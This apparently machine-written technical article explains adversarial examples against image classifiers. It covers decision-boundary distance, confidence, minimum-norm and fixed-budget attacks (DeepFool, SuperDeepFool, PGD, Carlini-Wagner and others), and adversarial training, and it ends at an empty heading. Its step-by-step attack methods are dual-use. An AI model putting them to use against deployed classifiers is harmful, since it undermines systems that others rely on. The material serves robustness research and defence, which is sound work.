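# Adversarial Training and Detection Based on Distance to the Decision Boundary and Confidence

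## Decision boundaries, distance and confidence

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, puts it in the wrong class. The changes are usually too faint for a person to notice. Some attacks look for the smallest change that works, which produces an example almost exactly on the classifier's decision boundary, where two classes tie. The classifier usually gives its wrong answer there with low confidence. As defences, researchers have used distance to the boundary to choose which adversarial examples a classifier should train on, and nearness to the boundary or low confidence to detect attacked inputs.

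### Scores, probabilities and the size of a change

Most of the evidence comes from neural networks that classify images. To such a network an image is a list of numbers. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes it a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For each class i the network computes a score zᵢ, known as a logit, and it predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

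pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the predicted class. The logit margin is the score of one class minus the highest score among the others, before any conversion to probabilities.

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x. The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in x. The usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A small norm is an imperfect proxy for a change that people can't see. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that commonly used limits allow visible changes.

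### The shortest way to the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. It divides the input space into regions, with one predicted class in each. The minimal perturbation is the shortest δ that takes x out of its own region, and the length of that δ is the distance to the boundary, which many papers call the margin. (Strictly, the shortest δ only reaches the tie. The prediction changes a hair further on.)

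Under the L2 norm, the minimal perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point where they meet, and its length is the straight-line distance from x to the boundary. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses these two properties to test whether an attack has found the true minimum. If a sphere grows around x until it first touches the boundary, the radius to the point of contact is the minimal perturbation. If that radius met the boundary at a slant, a nearby point on the boundary would be closer to x, and the sphere would have touched there first. This argument assumes that the boundary is smooth at the point of contact, and it does not account for the restriction of colour values to the range from 0 to 1.

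The distance to the decision boundary is measured in the direction in which the boundary is closest. Ordinary networks tolerate a good deal of random noise. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) conclude from this in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that the boundary is close in a few directions and much further away in most. Finding the closest direction exactly is infeasible for large networks, but an attack algorithm can find a perturbation that changes the predicted class. The length of that perturbation is an upper bound on the true distance.

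On the decision boundary, the top two classes have the same probability p. Since all the probabilities sum to one, 2p cannot exceed one, so the confidence is at most one half. With ten classes, it can be as low as one tenth.

### A worked example

In a classifier with two inputs and two classes, the logit margin of class A might be f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The classifier predicts A where f is positive and B where f is negative. With two classes, the softmax probability of A reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−f)).

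At the point (1, 1) the score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and the confidence is 0.88. The boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. For a linear classifier with weights w the minimal L2 perturbation has an exact formula, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, made the basis of an attack on neural networks:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Here w = (3, 4) and its length is 5, so r = −(2/25)(3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32). The nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.68), and the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. Under L-infinity, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so the distance is 2/7, about 0.29. Both coordinates fall by that amount, and the path is no longer perpendicular to the line.

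Multiplying every weight and the constant by ten gives 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 50, which is zero on the same line. Every prediction and distance stays the same, but the score at (1, 1) rises to 20 and the confidence to almost 1.

The last column of the table below gives the confidence in the wrong class just beyond the boundary. DeepFool reaches this point by multiplying its final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure that the input crosses the boundary.

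| All weights multiplied by | Score at (1, 1) | Confidence at (1, 1) | Distance to the boundary | Confidence in the wrong class after a 2% overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 200 | almost exactly 1 | 0.4 | 0.98 |

So confidence is guaranteed to be at most one half only on the boundary. How fast it rises past the boundary depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the boundary's location.

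### Confidence and distance in real networks

Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that multiplying a classifier's scores by a positive constant changes neither its decisions nor its adversarial examples. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a network that classifies film reviews, moving its mean confidence from 97% to 99.98% in one version and to 50% in another. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 88.96%. Under Textfooler, an attack that works word by word, the original network kept 18% accuracy and the overconfident version kept 54%, although their decisions were the same for any given input. Textfooler relies on how the predicted probability responds to each change, and near 100% the probability barely responds. Most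 of the gain disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the model.

Researchers call this kind of false result gradient masking. The attack relies on gradients, the directions in which a quantity rises fastest, but these vanish or point in unhelpful directions even though adversarial examples remain nearby. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a case in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its logits were so large that the gradient came out as zero for almost every colour value, and a standard attack failed. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work far better.

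The rescaling argument concerns comparisons between classifiers. Within a single classifier, confidence could still rank inputs by distance, and sometimes it nearly does. To a first approximation, the distance is the logit margin divided by the length of its gradient. In the linear example the gradient is the same everywhere, so the ranking is perfect. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so whether the ranking holds has to be tested. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) used an attack to estimate the distance for 10,000 test images on a range of adversarially trained networks, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by logit margin. For most of the networks the rank correlation was strong, up to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The exceptions were two CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with methods designed to enlarge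 the distance itself. A defence that uses confidence to rank inputs by distance therefore has to check that the ranking holds for the network it protects.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that go past it

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so its output lies at the boundary or just across it. A fixed-budget attack searches for the most damaging perturbation no larger than a set limit ε, called the budget.

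The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It starts at the image or at a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, usually −log of the probability of the correct class, with respect to the image. It takes a step that raises the loss, and if the step has left the permitted region it moves to the nearest permitted point. For an L-infinity budget one step is

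xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)),

where α is the step size and Π is the return to the permitted region. The loss keeps rising after the prediction has changed, so nothing in the procedure halts it at the boundary.

In the worked example, PGD with an L2 budget of 1 uses the whole budget and ends at (0.4, 0.2), where the score is −3 and the classifier predicts B with 95% confidence. With a budget of 0.3, it ends at (0.82, 0.76), still on the A side, so the attack fails. The distance to the boundary therefore determines which budgets suffice, whereas a run at one budget tests only that budget. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget, falls as the budget grows, at different rates for different defences. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 and found that 17 defences moved by at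 least five places in the ranking.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) treats the two families as ends of one trade-off between the size of the perturbation and the confidence of the mistake. An attacker can choose a point in between by looking for the smallest perturbation that puts the wrong class ahead by some amount κ, so low confidence results from the attacker's choice of a small κ. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the results with κ = 0 low-confidence adversarial examples and those with larger κ high-confidence ones. In the linear example, κ = 3 requires a perturbation of (2 + 3)/5 = 1 and leads to the same point (0.4, 0.2).

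### Training, detection and what the attacker knows

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against its current state. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and the outer problem is to choose the network's weights θ to minimise the average of that maximum loss over the training data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then attacks the updated network with the next batch. In 2017 their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard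 set of four attacks that needs no tuning to each model. Its clean accuracy, measured without an attack, is 93.6%. Across 98 such CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel reports that clean accuracy is on average 12 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and about 7.6 points below that of ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

A detector tries to catch a classifier's mistakes rather than correct them. It computes a number from each input and rejects the input if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs. The share of ordinary inputs rejected is the false positive rate, and a detection rate means little without it. Carlini and Wagner retested two detectors that caught about 98% of attacks on images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, for which the designers had made no claims, a detection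 rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%.

How well a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker is unaware of any detector and targets only the classifier. An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence and optimises against all of it, for example by adding the detector's output to the quantity that the attack minimises. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must come after the defence is completely specified, and that a changed defence needs a new attack. Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to defeat all ten detection methods they examined. Defenders then began to run adaptive attacks on their own work, but found them hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose evaluations had attempted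 adaptive attacks.

### Two uses for a defender

Distance to the decision boundary can be used in training. The minimal perturbation of a training image reaches the nearest point on the boundary, and its length is the image's distance to the boundary. Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image. Ding and colleagues argue that a budget set too small leaves the network fragile, one set too large reduces accuracy, and a single value is unlikely to suit images that differ in how ambiguous they are. A defender who can estimate the distance can train on the nearest adversarial example, fit the budget to each image, or give more weight to images close to the boundary.

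Distance and confidence can also be used to detect attacks. The output of a minimum-norm attack lies just across the boundary, typically with confidence not far above one half, and a tiny further change will often move it back. A defender can test for either sign. Both tests assume that the attacker stops just past the boundary, but an attacker who knows about them can go further. In the worked example, moving the input by 1 instead of 0.4 produces a wrong answer with 95% confidence, at a point 0.6 from the boundary, which is further from it than the original input was.

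## Measuring the distance to the boundary

Researchers estimate the distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary by running an attack and measuring the length of the perturbation it finds.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

In a linear classifier, each class's region has flat sides, and the formula from the previous section gives the distance to each side. The sides are curved in a deep network, and no formula describes them.

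There are too many nearby points to check them all. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) point out in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that a grid with 100 positions along each axis has 100ⁿ points in n dimensions, which comes to 10⁶¹⁴⁴ points for a CIFAR-10 image. Searching with gradients takes far less computation, but a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one point, so the search can end at a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. Mickisch and colleagues state, without proof, that finding the exact distance to the boundary is intractable for deep networks in general.

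A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance, so measured distances can be too long but never too short. A failed attack gives no bound. Scionis and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the size of the perturbation and point out that the measured curve can never lie below the true one, and that more computation can only lower it. They suggest that a developer can save computation by testing a new defence with a fast attack first. If the resulting curve already lies below the one an established defence got under a slower, more thorough attack, the developer can drop the new defence, because further attacks could only lower its curve. This conclusion holds only for the attacks used, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it.

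### DeepFool, step by step

DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly. For two classes, with a score f that is positive for one class and negative for the other, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the score f(xᵢ) and its gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at the current point.
2. Pretend that the classifier is linear, with that score and that gradient.
3. Compute the shortest step to the boundary of this linear classifier, rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².
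4. Take the step. If the predicted class has changed, stop. Otherwise start again from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of the steps, plus the 2% overshoot. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the procedure is a version of Newton's method for finding a zero of a function of many variables.

With more classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class k separately. It divides the gap between the two logits by the length of the gradient of that gap:

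|fₖ − f_c| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f_c‖,

where c is the original class. It then steps towards the class with the smallest value. Since it recomputes all these values at every step, the class it is heading for can change on the way. For L-infinity distances the divisor changes in the same way as in the linear case.

On one CIFAR-10 network in 2015, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while an earlier optimisation method took more than 50 seconds and found slightly longer perturbations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs, took only 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations were about five times as long as DeepFool's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool is greedy, meaning that it takes the step that looks best each time, and that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

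DeepFool can overestimate the distance to a curved boundary. Let f(x) = x₂ − x₁², so the boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁², and start at (0.5, 1). The score there is 0.75 and the gradient is (−1, 1), so the first step is (0.375, −0.375). This step reaches (0.875, 0.625), where the score is −0.14. DeepFool stops because the class has changed. Its perturbation has length 0.53, excluding the final 2% overshoot, while the true distance is 0.44.

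Some of the excess is overshoot, because the step crosses the parabola after 0.46 and continues past it. The rest comes from the step's direction, which DeepFool took from the gradient at the starting point. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so it follows the gradient at that meeting point, which is different.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found both faults in real networks. They attacked a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) with DeepFool on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then shrank the perturbations. The attack's success rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length, whereas it would have dropped as soon as the shrinking began if the perturbations had been minimal.

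They also measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A minimal L2 perturbation has a cosine of 1. DeepFool's perturbations had a cosine of 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on the larger WideResNet-28-10. A cosine of 0.21 is an angle of 78 degrees, so DeepFool's perturbations on that network are almost parallel to the boundary.

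### The projection step in SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool corrects the direction. It runs DeepFool from the original image x₀ until the class changes, at a point x̃. There it computes w, the gradient of the gap between the two logits, which is approximately the boundary's normal. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that points along w:

x = x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²] w

This replaces the boundary with a flat surface through x̃, perpendicular to w, and projects the original image onto it. If the new point is back in the original class, the algorithm runs DeepFool from there and projects again. A final line search moves the result back toward the original image until it reaches the boundary.

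In the parabola example, w is (−1.75, 1). The projection turns the perturbation (0.375, −0.375) into (0.44, −0.25), and the line search then shortens it.

| Parabola example, from (0.5, 1) | Length of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.530 |
| DeepFool with a line search | 0.457 |
| One projection and a line search | 0.442 |
| True distance | 0.442 |

In practice, too, the direction of DeepFool's perturbations seems to be a larger problem than their length. On a WideResNet-28-10, adding a line search to DeepFool reduced its median perturbation only from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one. SuperDeepFool also raised the cosine from 0.21 to 0.80, which is still an angle of 37 degrees, so shorter perturbations may be possible.

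Extra projections helped little in a comparison on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool's median perturbation size was 0.15, and three projections after every DeepFool step reduced it only to 0.14. Going all the way to the boundary before each projection reduced it to 0.10. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that each projection shortens the perturbation but can also undo some of the progress towards the boundary. They prove convergence results for the DeepFool step and the projection step separately, but not for alternating between them.

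### What the other attacks optimise

The Carlini-Wagner attack puts the size of the perturbation and the success of the attack into one quantity and minimises it:

‖δ‖² + c · max(M(x + δ), −κ)

M is the logit margin of the original class, and κ is the lead the attacker wants for the wrong class. If the weight c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary, so the attack has to repeat the whole minimisation for many values of c.

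DDN (decoupled direction and norm) avoids the weight by handling direction and length separately. It follows the gradient of the loss to choose a direction, then rescales the perturbation to a set length, which it reduces after a success and increases after a failure. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends the idea to other norms. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack by Croce and Hein, also needs no weight but is closer to DeepFool. It approximates the boundary with a flat surface and projects onto it, while keeping the perturbation as short as it can.

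Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran all of these attacks on an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10. FMN succeeded on 97.3% of the images, and the other attacks succeeded on all of them.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Median L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool | 25 | 0.09 |
| FMN | 100 | 0.11 |
| FAB | 100 | 0.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 90,000 | 0.12 |
| DDN | 100 | 0.13 |
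| DeepFool | 14 | 0.26 |

DeepFool's median here is 0.26, although the line-search comparison in the same paper gives 0.19 for the same architecture. With either figure, DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary is at least twice SuperDeepFool's. The other attacks find perturbations of similar length and differ mainly in how much computation they need. The developers were testing their own attack, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The upper bounds don't need the same caution, because a shorter perturbation that works is a better estimate no matter who found it.

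The gaps can be much larger on networks trained for robustness. On one such network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepFool's median distance was 5.31 and FAB's was 3.34. SuperDeepFool got 1.37 with 52 gradient computations, while ALMA, which uses an augmented Lagrangian to handle the misclassification constraint, got 1.26 with 1,000. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images. Using DeepFool alone would have overstated the median distance by a factor of more than four.

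A weak attack can also make comparisons between networks misleading. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool. Most of the apparent gain therefore arose because DeepFool overestimated the distance by more on the network with pooling.

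### Running several attacks and keeping the best result

Every successful attack gives a valid upper bound on the distance, so the obvious approach is to run several and keep the shortest perturbation for each image. Scionis and colleagues studied how to do this with limited computation. They collected seven minimum-norm algorithms, including DDN, FMN, ALMA and a new minimum-norm version of the PGD variant in AutoAttack. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They also ran most of the algorithms from five random starting points, and ran all of them with each of the nine most likely wrong classes as a target.

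The shortest perturbations from this whole pool served as the reference. A greedy procedure then built combinations of runs that used fewer queries in total. At each step, it gave more queries to the run that improved the average result most per query. The researchers used 17 defended networks to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images for each, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs).

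For L2 distances on the 13 test networks, a combination of attacks using 4,000 queries per image scored 98.8 on an index where 100 means that its robustness curve matches that of the whole pool of attacks. With 12,000 queries, the score was 99.6. At the standard L2 perturbation budgets, the 12,000-query combination found robust accuracies at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13 networks, and 1.5 percentage points lower on average. For one ImageNet network, it found a robust accuracy of 15.5%, compared with AutoAttack's 20.3%. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 points on average.

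The procedure gave DDN and FMN no queries for L2, presumably because other attacks in the pool found the same or shorter perturbations with fewer queries. DeepFool, SuperDeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and FAB were not in the pool, so the result doesn't apply to them. The index is also relative to the pool. A score of 99.6 means close to the best result of these seven algorithms, and how far that best result is from the true distance is unknown. All seven rely on gradients, so a network with gradient masking could make all of them fail at once.

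### Two checks on a measured distance

The two properties of a minimal perturbation give a practitioner two inexpensive tests.

If a perturbation still changes the prediction after being multiplied by 0.99, 0.98 and so on, it was longer than necessary. Repeated halving then finds a point where the same line crosses the boundary. Ten evaluations of the network locate this point to within a thousandth of the perturbation's length, without gradients. This search is well worth doing for DeepFool. For DDN and ALMA, it changed the median by at most 0.01 in tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. FMN and FAB already end with a search of this kind.

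One test of whether an attack has found the shortest L2 path to the boundary is to compute the gradient of the difference between the two tied logits at the crossing point, then take the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the perturbation. A cosine well below 1 suggests that a shorter perturbation exists in another direction. The calculation should leave out colour values that have reached 0 or 1, since the attack could not move them any further. The test does not carry over directly to L-infinity distance, where the shortest path is generally not perpendicular to the boundary.

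A perturbation can pass both tests and still not be the shortest. If the starting point for the same parabola is (0, 1), the score is 1 and the gradient is (0, 1), so DeepFool steps straight down to (0, 0), a distance of 1. That point is on the boundary, any shrinking makes the attack fail, and the cosine is 1. But the boundary point (0.71, 0.5) is only 0.87 from the start, because the parabola bends so tightly around the starting point that its lowest point is further away than its sides. Neither test can detect this because both depend only on where the attack ended. Random starting points and different attacks give a chance of landing somewhere else.

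### The shape of the boundary around an image

How often such problems arise depends on how the boundary curves. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature around 100 CIFAR-10 test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then repeatedly searched for the next shortest at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50. They did this for two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5.

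The table gives the accuracy after moving every image a fixed distance, either in the direction in which the boundary is closest or in the tenth direction found.

| L2 length | Ordinary network, closest direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
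| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.5 is enough in any of the ten directions. Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions and found that the distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added more. So a typical image has many directions in which the boundary is nearby, although 50 is still a small number out of 3,072. This makes distance easier to measure, since an attack that misses the best direction will often find one that is nearly as good.

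Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature, on 50 of the images. They used networks with a smooth activation function, because measuring curvature requires second derivatives. The boundary was more curved in the directions their attack found than in random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter. DeepFool's straight-line approximation should therefore work better on adversarially trained networks. The figures from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues only partly fit this prediction. Without a line search, DeepFool's median was 1.9 times SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary network, and 1.3, 1.9 and 1.2 times on three adversarially trained ones.

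Burfitt and colleagues measured the surface area of the decision boundary rather than the distance to it. They sampled random points and used FGSM to test whether each was within a small distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share of points within it is proportional to the boundary's surface area. Among convolutional networks, the usual type for images, those with a smaller boundary area were more accurate on new images. The relation was less stable for fully connected networks.

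They also found that after long training, many points far from the boundary had gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which left FGSM with no direction to follow. This problem matters for every attack in this section. These networks had not been designed to resist attack, so gradient masking can arise from ordinary training, and it is worst where the distance to the boundary is largest.

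### Cheaper substitutes

Even 25 gradient computations per image are a lot when training goes through 50,000 images many times. Researchers have therefore used quantities that a classifier or a standard attack produces anyway.

**The logit margin** takes one forward pass to compute. Ngnawé and colleagues found that it often ranks images well by distance to the boundary in adversarially trained networks, but this is not guaranteed in general. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that however large a point's logit margin and however small its loss, the output can still change arbitrarily fast around it.

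Their proof constructs a two-class linear classifier. The score of class 1 is A at the chosen point and falls by n per unit of distance in one direction, while the score of class 2 is always zero. The logit margin at the chosen point is then A, the slope is n, and the boundary is A/n away. With A = 20, the distance is 2 when n = 10 and 0.02 when n = 1,000, but the confidence is 0.999999998 in both cases.

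This result shows that such behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs in trained networks. A steep slope alone does not put a point near the boundary, because the distance depends on the ratio of the margin to the slope. With A = 20,000 and n = 1,000, for example, the distance is 20. DeepFool's first step estimates the distance by dividing the logit margin by the length of its gradient, which requires a backward pass.

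Asante and colleagues also have some indirect evidence from training. They ran PGD on only a fifth of each batch of CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 31.9% when they chose that fifth by logit margin, the same as with a random choice, and 38.5% when they chose the images whose logits changed most under small alterations such as flips and shifts. I would not rely heavily on this, since their full adversarial training reached only 36.1%, which is low for CIFAR-10.

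Confidence contains no more information about distance to the boundary than the logits do, and sometimes less. With two classes, confidence and the logit margin rank inputs identically, except where rounding creates ties. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, confidence rounds to exactly 1 at a logit margin of about 17, so all inputs with larger margins have the same confidence.

Confidence is also a poor guide to how distance changes during training. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the average distance to the boundary over 40 passes through the training data of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The distance jumped after the first pass and then declined, while the error rate also fell. They did not track confidence, but this kind of training raises the probability of the correct class, so confidence presumably rose as the boundary moved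 closer. The images a network got wrong were closer to its boundary on average than the ones it got right. DeepFool's error may also have changed during training, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact distances.

**The number of PGD steps** needed to change the prediction is a by-product of adversarial training, and some methods use it to weight training examples. It is more directly related to distance than confidence is. If PGD starts at the image, moves each colour value by at most α per step, and changes the prediction after k steps, then the boundary is at most kα away in the L-infinity norm.

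But the step count is a coarse measure of distance. In the linear example from the previous section, the L-infinity distance was 2/7, or about 0.29. With steps of 0.1, PGD crosses the boundary on the third step, as it would if the distance were 0.21. The budget also limits what the count can measure. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps in a straight line use up the budget, and later steps only move the image around inside it. An image that crosses the boundary on the ninth step is therefore at most 8/255 from it, and may be no further away than one that crosses on the fourth. Images that never cross all get the same score, however far from the boundary they are.

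## Training on the nearest adversarial example

The simplest way to use a minimum-norm attack in training is to label the point it finds with the original image's correct class and train the network on that point. If the network learns to classify the point correctly, the decision boundary has moved past it.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2015 on four small networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran DeepFool on the training images, then trained each network for five more passes on only the perturbed images, at half the earlier learning rate. For comparison, they did the same with FGSM examples and with ordinary images.

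Training on DeepFool's examples increased the average distance, as measured by DeepFool, by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Training on FGSM examples sometimes reduced it. The error rates on ordinary test images also moved in opposite directions:

| Network | Test error after ordinary images | After DeepFool examples | After FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
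| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The researchers suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too long. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3, which changes the length but not the direction, and fine-tuned on the results. The longer the perturbations, the less robust the network became. They suggest that a long perturbation can turn one digit into another, such as a 1 into a 7, so that the label is wrong.

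Long perturbations are not necessarily bad for training. In tests by Paiton and colleagues, adversarial training made a network far more robust with a perturbation budget about five times the ordinary network's typical distance. One difference is that adversarial training makes new examples as the network changes, while the 2015 experiment used one fixed set for all five passes. The gains of 40% and 50% are uncertain because DeepFool both made the training examples and measured the result, and it can overestimate the distance by different amounts on different networks.

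### DDN training

The Carlini-Wagner attack is too slow to make new examples for every training batch, so *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) uses the faster DDN attack for adversarial training. DDN training minimises the loss at the closest adversarial example, while PGD training uses the worst point within the perturbation budget.

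The CIFAR-10 experiment trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ordinary images for 200 epochs, then on DDN examples alone for 30 more, shortening any perturbation longer than 1 to exactly 1. The final network correctly classified 39.9% of test images under attacks limited to perturbations of length 1. The attacks found no adversarial example within that limit for these images. When training includes an image like this, its perturbation is shortened to 1, so the network trains at a fixed distance, much as in PGD training.

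The DDN network kept 67.6% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, against 56.1% for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.0% against 87.3%. On MNIST, with a budget of 1.5, the DDN network kept 87.2% accuracy and the PGD network 67.3%. But Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against L-infinity perturbations, and these tests used L2 perturbations. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training on the nearest example from the effect of training for the norm used in the tests.

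Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to test several networks trained for L2 robustness, with a budget of 0.5. The DDN network had a robust accuracy of 66.4%, so the original evaluation had been nearly right. A network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained with PGD under the L2 norm reached 69.2%, with a clean accuracy of 90.8%. DDN training therefore no longer had an advantage at this budget when compared with PGD training under the same norm, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

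### SuperDeepFool training

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues repeated the procedure with SuperDeepFool, which finds shorter perturbations. They also used a WideResNet-28-10, which they trained for 200 passes on ordinary images and then 60 on SuperDeepFool examples. They limited the attack to six iterations and the perturbations to a length of 2.6. They compared their network with the one from Rony and colleagues.

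| | SuperDeepFool training | DDN training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Mean distance, measured with SuperDeepFool | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Mean distance, measured with DDN | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Mean distance, measured with ALMA | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Mean distance, measured with FMN | 1.48 | 1.47 |

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) points out that a network can overfit to the attack that made its training examples. Such a network would resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that this did not happen here, because SuperDeepFool still found the shortest perturbations of the five attacks they tried. The two networks barely differed under FMN, but its perturbations were much longer than the other attacks', so they are weak evidence of the true distances.

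The new network's mean distance was 31% larger, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5 was only 0.6 percentage points higher. Robust accuracy at that budget rises only when an image's distance goes from below 0.5 to above it. The median distance was already 0.73 after DDN training, and rose to 1.01. Much of the increase therefore seems to have come from images that were already more than 0.5 from the decision boundary.

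Under L-infinity AutoAttack at 8/255, the gain was 8.4 points. An L-infinity perturbation of that size can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, so this test can include perturbed images further from the original, where the new network had gained more. That may explain the difference between the two results.

These gains may not be due to the better attack alone, because the new network also had twice as many passes of adversarial training as the DDN network and a length limit of 2.6 instead of 1. Separating these effects would require an experiment that changed only the attack. The SuperDeepFool network has about the same clean accuracy as Engstrom and colleagues' PGD network. If its robust accuracy is 0.6 points above the 66.4% that Croce and Hein measured for DDN training, it is about 67%, below the PGD network's 69.2%.

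### The objective of MMA training

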